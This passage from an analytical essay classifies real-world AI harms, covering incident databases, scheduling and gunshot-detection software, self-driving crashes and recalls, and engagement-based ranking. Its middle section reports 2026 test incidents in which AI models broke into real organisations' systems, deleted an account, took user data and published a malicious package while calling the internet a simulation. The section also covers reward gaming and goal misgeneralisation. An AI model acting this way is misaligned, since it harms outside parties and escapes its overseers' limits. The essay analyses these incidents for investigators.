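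AI failures were the most common mechanism, linked to 89 of the 200 incidents. But Hoffmann's definition of an AI failure includes errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, so the 89 include both broken systems and systems that met a poor specification. Software that allocated hours of home care in Arkansas seems to have been faulty. It handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of the people in the programme. The same category includes COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Hoffmann mentions no coding error, and COMPAS may well have worked as its developers specified.

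The count can't show how common integration harm is, either. Hoffmann suspects that the database underrepresents it because journalists prefer more spectacular stories. The database is also poorly suited to recording harms that don't happen as separate incidents, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

Hoffmann's study and Raji and colleagues' paper classify the same case differently. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam, and the software flagged 97 per cent of British tests as suspicious. The British government then cancelled visas based on the results. Raji and colleagues call this a design failure, because the system did too little to protect people from false accusations. Hoffmann calls it a failure of human oversight, because staff who reviewed the flagged recordings confirmed more than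 half of them as invalid. Both explanations are right, so an investigator who stopped at the first one would have missed a problem that also needed fixing.

### When the setting is part of the cause

Hoffmann's main example of integration harm is software that Starbucks used to plan its employees' shifts. It predicted how busy each shop would be and assigned staff to match. Employees' schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely, so they couldn't plan their lives or count on a steady income.

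The answers to the four questions are the same as for the emergency brake. The software did what the company wanted, and Hoffmann considers it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship. A perfect copy would have produced the same schedules. Better predictions of customer traffic wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the number of customers changes from day to day.

An engineer using ISO's terms might call this an insufficiency of specification, since nobody had specified that employees need predictable hours. Hoffmann attributes the problem to a mismatch between the software and the workplace. In this case, both descriptions lead to the same fix. The company could require two weeks' notice and a minimum number of hours, and accept a higher wage bill.

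ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire, is harder to repair in this way. The Chicago police began using it in 2016. According to a 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann cites, it led to about 70 dispatches a day over the following six years, twice as many as before. Officers took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator when they arrived.

More accurate microphones might have reduced the number of alerts, but each remaining alert would still have taken officers away from other calls. A specification for a gunshot detector is unlikely to cover burglary response times, so finding the harm required measuring the whole police force's work before and after the system arrived. Whether the system is worth having also depends on how much people value a quick response to gunfire compared with a quick response to everything else, which can't be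 determined by testing the detector.

Both cases are close to what Shah and colleagues call structural risks, which their paper describes in two ways that don't quite agree. In the summary, a risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. In the detailed section, a risk is structural if nobody intends the harm and its cause extends over long enough that there is, in principle, plenty of opportunity to counteract it. The Starbucks schedules fit only the second description, because the harm was unintended and built up over many weeks, but one company could have prevented it by changing one piece of software.

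The first description is more useful to an investigator because it points to who could have prevented the harm. Starbucks could have changed its scheduling rules, and Chicago could have changed its dispatch rules or dropped the system. Scheduling software that causes integration harm in one shop would cause a structural problem across the industry if every chain used it and a company that guaranteed regular hours lost business to cheaper rivals. No single company could then easily fix the problem, and employees would need a law or an industry-wide agreement.

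### A bad objective can be a gap in the specification or a misaligned system

Even when experts know exactly what happened in a case, they can label it differently, each correctly under their own definitions. Salay and colleagues imagined a car that exploits its own sensors, and blamed a faulty reward function. Shah and colleagues would call the same case *specification gaming*, which they treat as a source of misalignment. An ISO engineer could call it an insufficiency of specification, because the car did what the reward specified and the reward was wrong.

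The disagreement becomes clearer if we separate what the affected people need, what the developer wants, what the training objective rewards, and what the trained system actually pursues. Any two neighbours in this sequence can come apart:

- **The developer wants one thing and the objective rewards another.** In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification.
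- **The objective rewards one thing and the system pursues another.** Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that place" had earned the same reward, so nothing in the training had told them apart. This is *goal misgeneralisation*.
- **The developer gets what it wants, but people need something else.** A company might want clicks, train a ranking system to maximise clicks, and get clicks, while its users become miserable.

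Most writers would accept the word "misalignment" for the first two, but they disagree about the company that wanted clicks. Shah and colleagues define misalignment by the developer's intent, so a system that delivers the clicks its developer wanted is aligned. Bengio and colleagues define it as a tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". By that definition, a ranking system can be aligned with the company that built it but misaligned with society.

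For sorting cases, the narrow definition of misalignment is better, as long as nobody mistakes "aligned" for "harmless". Under it, a harmful product counts as "aligned" if its developer wanted the harmful result or cared only about revenue, which is a good argument for the broader definition. But if every product that works against somebody's interests is misaligned, the label no longer helps an investigator decide where to look. Engineers can change the training when a system doesn't behave as its developer wishes, but when those wishes conflict with the public interest, managers, customers or regulators have to change what the developer wants.

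Some cases are still hard to classify, because Shah and colleagues ask whether the designers *would* endorse the reasons for a harmful output, and people often can't say until they see the results. Starbucks' managers may never have thought about a parent who has to find childcare by the next morning. If they would have rejected such schedules after seeing their effects, the scheduling software starts to look misaligned even under the narrow definition. An investigator can avoid some of this guesswork by relying on what the developer wrote down or decided at the time, though that again rewards developers who write down very little.

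### A mixed case from 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in 2026 that show how several causes can combine. All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, which test hacking skills. According to Anthropic's first account, on 30 July, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected, and Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

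At first, this looked mainly like a fault in the testing arrangements. TechSpot quoted Anthropic as blaming a "failure of operational security". The company revised its diagnosis in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been isolated as planned, but it also identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

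In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target and then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because the company's website was reachable from the exercise network. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. Four separate runs of the exercise led to the same mistake about the same company, which is close to testing a perfect copy of the system.

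The task was also poorly specified, since none of the instructions said which systems the model was allowed to attack. When the researchers reran part of the Opus 4.7 incident with a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, the model acted against the company in about 23 per cent of runs, down from 69 per cent. With an explicit prohibition from the operator, it never did. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already accepted that it was.

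A test environment automatically shut down the machine that an unreleased research model was targeting. The model ran experiments to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5 per cent of cases, so the original run probably ended well by luck.

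Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository that most Python programmers rely on. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model usually described the internet as a simulation.

The reruns suggest that Mythos 5 could tell a real network from a simulated one. If it couldn't, it had a performance insufficiency, or made a mistake in DeepMind's terms. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the individual pieces of evidence, they judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. In another test, the researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real just before the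 model committed to the upload. The share of runs in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about equally often. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet.

So the model could recognise its surroundings, but either didn't do so or didn't act on what it recognised. This doesn't show that it knowingly attacked real systems. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs of unexpressed doubts. DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends on what a system "knows", and here even the developer, with full access to the model and the ability to replay the event, couldn't determine that. An outside investigator would usually have much less evidence.

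It is also debatable whether any of the models pursued another goal. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other models and no attempt to hide the evidence. The models tried to capture the flag, as instructed, and gave too little weight to everyone else. One can call that a different goal from "capture the flag without harming outsiders", or the same goal with a missing constraint. Anthropic calls it misalignment, using the word more broadly than "pursuing goals other than those its developers intended".

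While training Mythos 5, Anthropic tried exercises with an impossible task, in which the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. It left these exercises out of the released version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, tried to give up after accidentally making its own target unreachable. The command for ending the task didn't work because of another configuration error, so the model carried on and broke into somebody else's machine.

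Two other pieces of evidence help separate the causes. The UK AI Security Institute reported its own incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so this kind of behaviour doesn't require a configuration error. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended it in every rerun from the moment its target disappeared. The lack of an acceptable way to stop was therefore part of the problem.

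An incident report that called all this "misconfiguration" or "misalignment" would leave out causes that need different fixes. The testing company has to isolate its environment, whoever writes the task has to state its limits and provide a way out, and Anthropic has to change the training. An outside check matters because Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. Anthropic has commissioned an independent investigation from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

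### How much these harms matter

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of them. They recommend making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking actions before a system carries them out, and introducing systems in stages. The two main exceptions they see are military uses and research that might produce a dangerous technology before anyone understands the danger. Their argument concerns "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. A wrongful arrest or a fatal car crash falls far below that level.

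Raji and colleagues start from cases such as a Michigan algorithm that falsely flagged more than 20,000 claims for unemployment benefit as fraudulent. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. Raji and colleagues argue that scholars and policymakers take it for granted that AI systems work when discussing whether the systems are fair, explainable or open to misuse. If a product doesn't work, there are no benefits to weigh against its harms, and it shouldn't be on the market.

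These positions are compatible up to a point, since a problem can ruin thousands of lives without threatening humanity. The main disagreement is about whether developers and their customers will apply safety engineering. Shah and colleagues are optimistic on the condition that people continue to apply it, but the record outside aviation, medicine and similar fields isn't encouraging. In Arkansas, people complained about their care hours, but neither the agency nor the software vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. Hoffmann notes that AI standards are still at an early stage, and that developers can ignore safety practices where no law requires them.

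More capable systems won't remove all of these harms. Better recognition would help the car on the motorway, but better forecasts wouldn't have given Starbucks' employees regular hours. Hoffmann finds only a weak connection so far between a system's capabilities and the risk of harm, and many of the cases in the study involve simple, single-purpose software. Greater capability can make an error more damaging, because a system that can act on its own can do more before anyone notices. Anthropic didn't find the January 2026 incident with Opus 4.6 until August.

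Some of what Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 is now out of date. They called fears of losing control of highly intelligent systems "extremely premature", and argued that such fears assume the industry can get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective. AI systems can now pursue a stated objective for many hours. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It tried one email provider after another until it found one that got it an account on PyPI. Even Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 statement that agents often cannot adapt to unexpected obstacles already looks dated.

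The incidents were not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since they use the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The sessions ended when they ran out of time or tokens, or when a model stopped or lost access. But people had lost track of what the systems were doing, and it is no longer premature to plan for worse incidents. Raji and colleagues also thought that hype drove much of the discussion about misuse of language models, although they accepted that the threats were credible. Since then, Hoffmann reports, state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China have used ChatGPT to deceive their targets, and criminals have used it to write malicious software.

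Their central claim has held up better. Bengio and colleagues report that systems have generally become more reliable, but that no combination of methods yet ensures they are reliable enough for critical uses. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions, although leading models can pass medical exams.

The contrast Raji and colleagues drew between systems that fail and systems that are dangerous because they work too well no longer holds, because a single system can fit both descriptions. Mythos 5 was skilled enough to get a malicious package onto PyPI, and in the process it described a real payment page as a simulated one.

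## Driving systems that misread the road

Some of the best-documented cases of harm from systems that work as designed involve automated driving, because the cars record what their software does and US regulators require companies to report serious crashes. A crash may begin when a camera misses something, but the car's response also depends on several later steps, each with its own limits.

### From sensor to brakes

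A driving system first senses its surroundings. Cameras record light, radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes, and lidar does the same with laser light. Software then *detects* objects in the data and classifies them, for example as vehicles or pedestrians. *Tracking* links the detections of one object over time, which gives its speed and heading. *Prediction* estimates where the object will go in the next few seconds, and *planning* chooses a path and speed for the car. A controller turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one trained network, but the network still has to do the same work.

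The limits of sensing and detection are mostly performance limits. Glare can wash out a camera image, and a classifier may not recognise an overturned lorry. Specification also matters, because developers choose the classes, and anything that fits none of them is labelled "other". Tracking software can lose an object behind a bus, and developers also have to specify what happens to an object's record when its label changes. Prediction relies heavily on assumptions about behaviour, so a car may correctly detect a cyclist but expect the cyclist to stay in lane when they are about to turn across the car's path.

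Planning depends on all these earlier results. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) examines a planner for German motorways. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner receives a list of nearby objects, with a prediction for each over the next six seconds. It allows for some uncertainty by using a range of speeds or a box around each object's position, but it assumes that the list is complete and the map fully accurate. The car hands control to the driver or brings itself to a safe state if the data stop arriving. But if the data arrive on time and are wrong, the planner calculates a path that suits the reported scene rather than the real one.

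The planner also receives a single value for the road's grip across the whole area ahead, with a margin for error. If a patch of ice has less grip than the margin allows for, the planner could plan harder braking than the tyres can deliver. Conrad and Schildbach exclude pedestrians and bicycles from the operating domain, but a person who gets out of a broken-down car may still be standing on the motorway.

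Tire grip and the brakes limit how hard a car can slow down. Developers may set a lower limit so that the car doesn't brake violently for a false alarm.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added an experimental driving system, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

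The system reported no sensor or system failures. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour and was more than 100 metres away. Even within Uber's limits on braking, it could have stopped in roughly 40 metres. It didn't brake for her, because the software never predicted that she would cross the road:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
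|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

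Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the object was moving steadily from left to right. If a label lasted long enough, the software assigned the object a typical goal, such as following the lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it no longer could, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In every emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it didn't alert the operator when that second began. After the delay, it would brake up to the limit only if that could still prevent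 the collision. By then it couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was still travelling at about 63 kilometres an hour when it hit her.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much the braking rules mattered. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres away and moving at 19.3 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it needed to brake at

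$$\frac{v^2}{2d}=\frac{19.3^2}{2\times 22}\approx 8.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

To stop before hitting her, the car would have had to brake harder than Uber's limit allowed, but less hard than the roughly 9 m/s² that the police found it could achieve on that road. In practice, brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but far more slowly. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour. With Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 56 kilometres an hour. After the one-second delay, the car was less than four metres from her.

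The NTSB doesn't use ISO's categories, but its findings fit them fairly well:

| Limit | Step | Kind of insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The label kept changing | Detection | Performance |
| The design made no provision for pedestrians outside crossings | Detection and prediction | Specification |
| The software dropped the tracking history when the label changed | Tracking | Specification |
| The software delayed emergency braking by one second | Planning | Specification |
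| The car didn't brake hard unless it could avoid the collision | Planning and braking | Specification |

According to the NTSB, the software could predict that someone would cross in the middle of a block, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The way Uber had specified the later steps made the classifier's weakness much more dangerous. If the software had kept her tracking history, it might have predicted her path correctly despite the wrong labels.

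Uber's changes after the crash support this reading. The updated software kept an object's history when its label changed, and it would brake up to its limit to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Neither change needed a better sensor. The one-second delay is harder to judge, because needless hard braking is also dangerous. Uber had specified the delay to compensate for false alarms, and relied on the human operator to handle real emergencies.

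Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

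The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in the US, where drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the signals are off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped as required but drove on too early. In an Atlanta case described by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a car drove around the front of a bus and past its stop arm while students were getting off.

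NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company's software has a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. The rule had been in place for some time without causing problems of this kind. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a waiting car as blocking a bus and move it on.

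The priority given to the rule was therefore an insufficiency of specification in planning, which was harmless until Waymo changed the prediction step. Testing the new prediction software alone might not have revealed the problem, because the dangerous behaviour depended on how the planner used its predictions.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The fix made staying stopped for a bus take priority over getting out of the way. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which it had already updated. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A few days earlier, Waymo had said it believed the update had "meaningfully improved" performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

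By late January, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had solved the problem and what caused the later incidents. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported.

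The faulty release was on the road for about two months before Waymo finished the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85 per cent of them would have come after the fix. A majority after the fix therefore doesn't show that it achieved nothing, particularly when the public documents give no total. Violations may also have occurred during a period without citations, since a police officer or a camera has to record each one.

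NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote employee, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The preliminary account does not mention the software concluding that the car was blocking the bus. If the account is complete, the hazardous behaviour was the same as in the autumn but had a different cause, because the software needed help to interpret the signals and then acted on a wrong answer.

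A repeated failure can still have a simple explanation, such as an incomplete repair. But repairing one rule prevents only the failures that depend on that rule. Cars may also pass a school bus because they don't detect the stop arm, don't recognise an unusual bus, or receive bad advice. An engineer can check a replacement connector against the part's specification, but Waymo could implement its new rule perfectly and still have cars that pass school buses. The fix has to meet a requirement for the whole car, which is to stay stopped until the bus's signals are off.

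Waymo's other recalls also concern situations that ordinary drivers understand from signs and gestures. In June it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo has no final remedy for the freeway problem yet, so the cars are staying off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). This narrows the operating domain to keep the cars away from the conditions that trigger the insufficiency, but doesn't correct it.

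### Why a regulator's defect is wider than a fault

In its recall report, Waymo estimates that 100 per cent of the affected vehicles have the defect. That figure would be surprising for a broken part, but it is expected for a software design that every car shares, since any car built exactly to that design would also have driven past the bus.

Under US vehicle safety law, a defect can be in a vehicle's performance, and the law covers unreasonable risk from design as well as construction. NHTSA can therefore ask for a recall without finding a fault in the engineering sense, such as a coding error or a broken sensor. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid a recall by writing a weak specification and meeting it.

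In January 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. The agency is examining how the system is supposed to behave near schools. If the car followed its design, the question is whether the design called for enough caution at drop-off time.

Because the legal term is wider, a list of recalls mixes broken parts, coding errors, poor specifications and techniques that don't perform well enough. The number of recalls therefore doesn't measure how common functional insufficiencies are.

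### Tesla and reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced software to detect when visibility became too poor for the cameras, so that the car could warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. By the time it closed that phase of the investigation on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes that NHTSA learned of from Tesla's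 responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA has moved the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that may come before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA opening notice, 2026). Officials were checking whether six more crashes were connected (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*). In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence and still referred to an "alleged defect" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), so it had not yet concluded that the cars were defective.

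The car in this case may have two insufficiencies. Glare can prevent it from detecting the vehicle ahead, a familiar limit of cameras, and the software that should notice the glare may also miss it. A warning system protects people only if it works when the main system doesn't, but the same light or dust could affect both. Radar might provide separate evidence of a vehicle ahead, though it has its own limits.

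The July letter asks Tesla to sort reduced-visibility conditions into those in which FSD stays on, those in which it hands over control, and those it cannot recognise. The last group is the most worrying and the hardest for Tesla to list, because the car can't report a condition it doesn't detect. A developer can find such conditions by comparing the system's assessment with other evidence, such as a human's judgement of the same video.

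NHTSA also asks how long each response takes. A warning half a second before a crash is of little use, so a detector that recognises every patch of fog could still be too slow.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a new way of processing the cameras' light signals, which it claims eliminates the glare problem. In March, NHTSA did not know which cars had the new method, and in July it asked for test results. Even if the method eliminates the glare problem, fog and dust can still block the light between a vehicle and the camera.

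### Components rated as not safety-critical

Tesla's detector has an obvious safety purpose, but other AI components may receive less scrutiny because engineers have judged that their malfunctions would not be dangerous enough to require more. Hazards below A, the lowest grade in ISO 26262, are rated QM ("quality management"), meaning that ordinary quality control is sufficient.

Four engineers at the chip company Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) that this rating doesn't rule out hazards from functional insufficiencies. They examine a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, which requires the car to recognise when it is on one. In their example, the car is on a similar road beside the motorway but wrongly locates itself on the motorway. It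 offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car may then leave its lane and hit something.

The engineers assess this hazard under two standards, with the same scores for severity and controllability, because it could cause severe injuries but a driver can normally control the situation. Under ISO 26262, a low exposure score lowers the rating to QM (quality management), and the engineers assign no special safety measures because the driver is responsible for using the feature on the right road. The initial evaluation under ISO 21448 excludes exposure, so the developer still has to assess the remaining risk.

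As an argument about paperwork, this is convincing, because a QM rating covers malfunctions and a company shouldn't use it to judge performance. Relying on the driver is also a weak safeguard here, because the driver may not know which roads the feature supports, and the car has just misjudged that itself.

The example is theoretical, though, and includes no crash data. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk would exceed the acceptable level. They also conclude that every AI perception component needs a full assessment, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one example. A quick first check might be enough to clear many components that can't affect steering, braking or the driver's actions.

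The later links still matter under their sample requirements, which allow the road classifier one error in ten hours of driving under normal conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, that is one error per 1,000 kilometres. Their example of an acceptable risk for the whole system is one undesired event per million kilometres. To meet that limit, no more than one classification error in a thousand could lead to such an event, so other sensors and safeguards would have to deal with the rest. If tests showed that the total risk was still too high, the engineers would tighten the classifier's requirements.

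### Crash rates compared with human drivers

None of these cases shows that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and Waymo reports that its cars are safer. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the figure as a 92 per cent reduction and cites a March 2025 review by the technology site Ars Technica, which found that human drivers had caused the vast majority of Waymo's reported accidents.

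These differences are large, and they are based on a lot of driving. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were then covering about two million miles a week. Even if the true reduction were only half what Waymo claims, many pedestrians would avoid injury. But Waymo chose the comparison, and the size of the reduction depends on which human drivers are included. A fair comparison has to use similar streets, weather and times of day, and allow for minor crashes that people never report. Comparing deaths requires far more miles because they are much rarer than injuries.

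The school-bus problem also looks small when measured by distance, because most miles involve no stopped school bus. In the roughly nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the completed fix, the fleet drove about 18 million miles. With 12 citations, that is one per 1.5 million miles. For a child getting off a bus, the relevant figure is how often a car drives past a stopped bus when it meets one, and Waymo didn't include that figure in the recall report. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers commit the same violation, but the report omits those numbers too. Human drivers do pass stopped buses; in the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

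A fleet can therefore have fewer crashes overall and still respond badly to one uncommon situation. Because the cars share software, one update can introduce or fix a problem in all of them. One release in September changed the behaviour of some 3,000 cars, but the fix reached all of them within 12 days, faster than any driving school could retrain that many drivers.

Waymo's figures can't establish how safe Tesla's FSD is, because FSD's crashes reflect both the software and the driver supervising it. We also can't calculate a crash rate from nine crashes among more than three million vehicles without knowing how far those vehicles drove with FSD on, and how much of that was in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would provide some of this information. The crash count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented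 the company from identifying crashes consistently.

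## Recommender and ranking systems that optimise the measure they were given

Ranking software, which orders social media feeds and search results, can cause harm even when it predicts people's behaviour correctly. Its developers usually set it to favour whatever people will click on, reply to or keep watching. Clicks, replies and viewing time are *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure, such as whether people are glad they read a post.

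### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed. As X (2026) describes it, the software first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. It removes duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. A neural network then uses the person's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely they are to take each of fifteen actions on each post. The actions include liking, replying, reposting, pausing to read, muting the author and reporting the post. The software combines the estimates into a score:

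$$S(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)$$

Here $P(a\mid u,i)$ is the probability that user $u$ takes action $a$ on post $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocking and reporting have negative ones. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author, the software sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

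*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. It reports that most large platforms rank mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes, comments, viewing time and so on. The full formulas often have hundreds of extra terms, but the core is usually a weighted sum of these predictions.

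People choose the weights, and their choice strongly affects the ranking. Code that Twitter released in 2023 valued a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of X's published code, also finds a small weight for each second of expected reading time, so that about two minutes adds as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

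Suppose a platform uses the 2023 weights for likes, reposts and replies, and has to order two posts for one reader. Post A insults the political party she supports. Post B is a friend's account of cleaning up after a flood. The probabilities are invented:

| Action | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 30% |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| Reply | 27 | 5% | 1% |
| **Score** | | **1.37** | **0.47** |

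Post A ranks first, with almost three times the score of post B, and every probability in the table may be right. If the platform showed both posts to 1,000 readers like her, 50 would reply to A, mostly to object, and 10 would reply to B. If asked afterwards, 800 might say they wanted more posts like B and only 100 more like A, but the formula does not include their answers.

A better neural network wouldn't help, because there is no error to remove. To rank post B above post A, the company would have to lower the weight on replies below 4.5 or add another term to the formula. It couldn't easily rely on a "not interested" button. If one reader in a hundred pressed it on post A and nobody did on post B, the button would need a weight of about −90 to bring the two posts level.

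### Cost as a measure of medical need

The same problem can arise with a single prediction. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used US algorithm for finding patients with complex health needs so they could get extra help. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's healthcare would cost, which seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more to treat.

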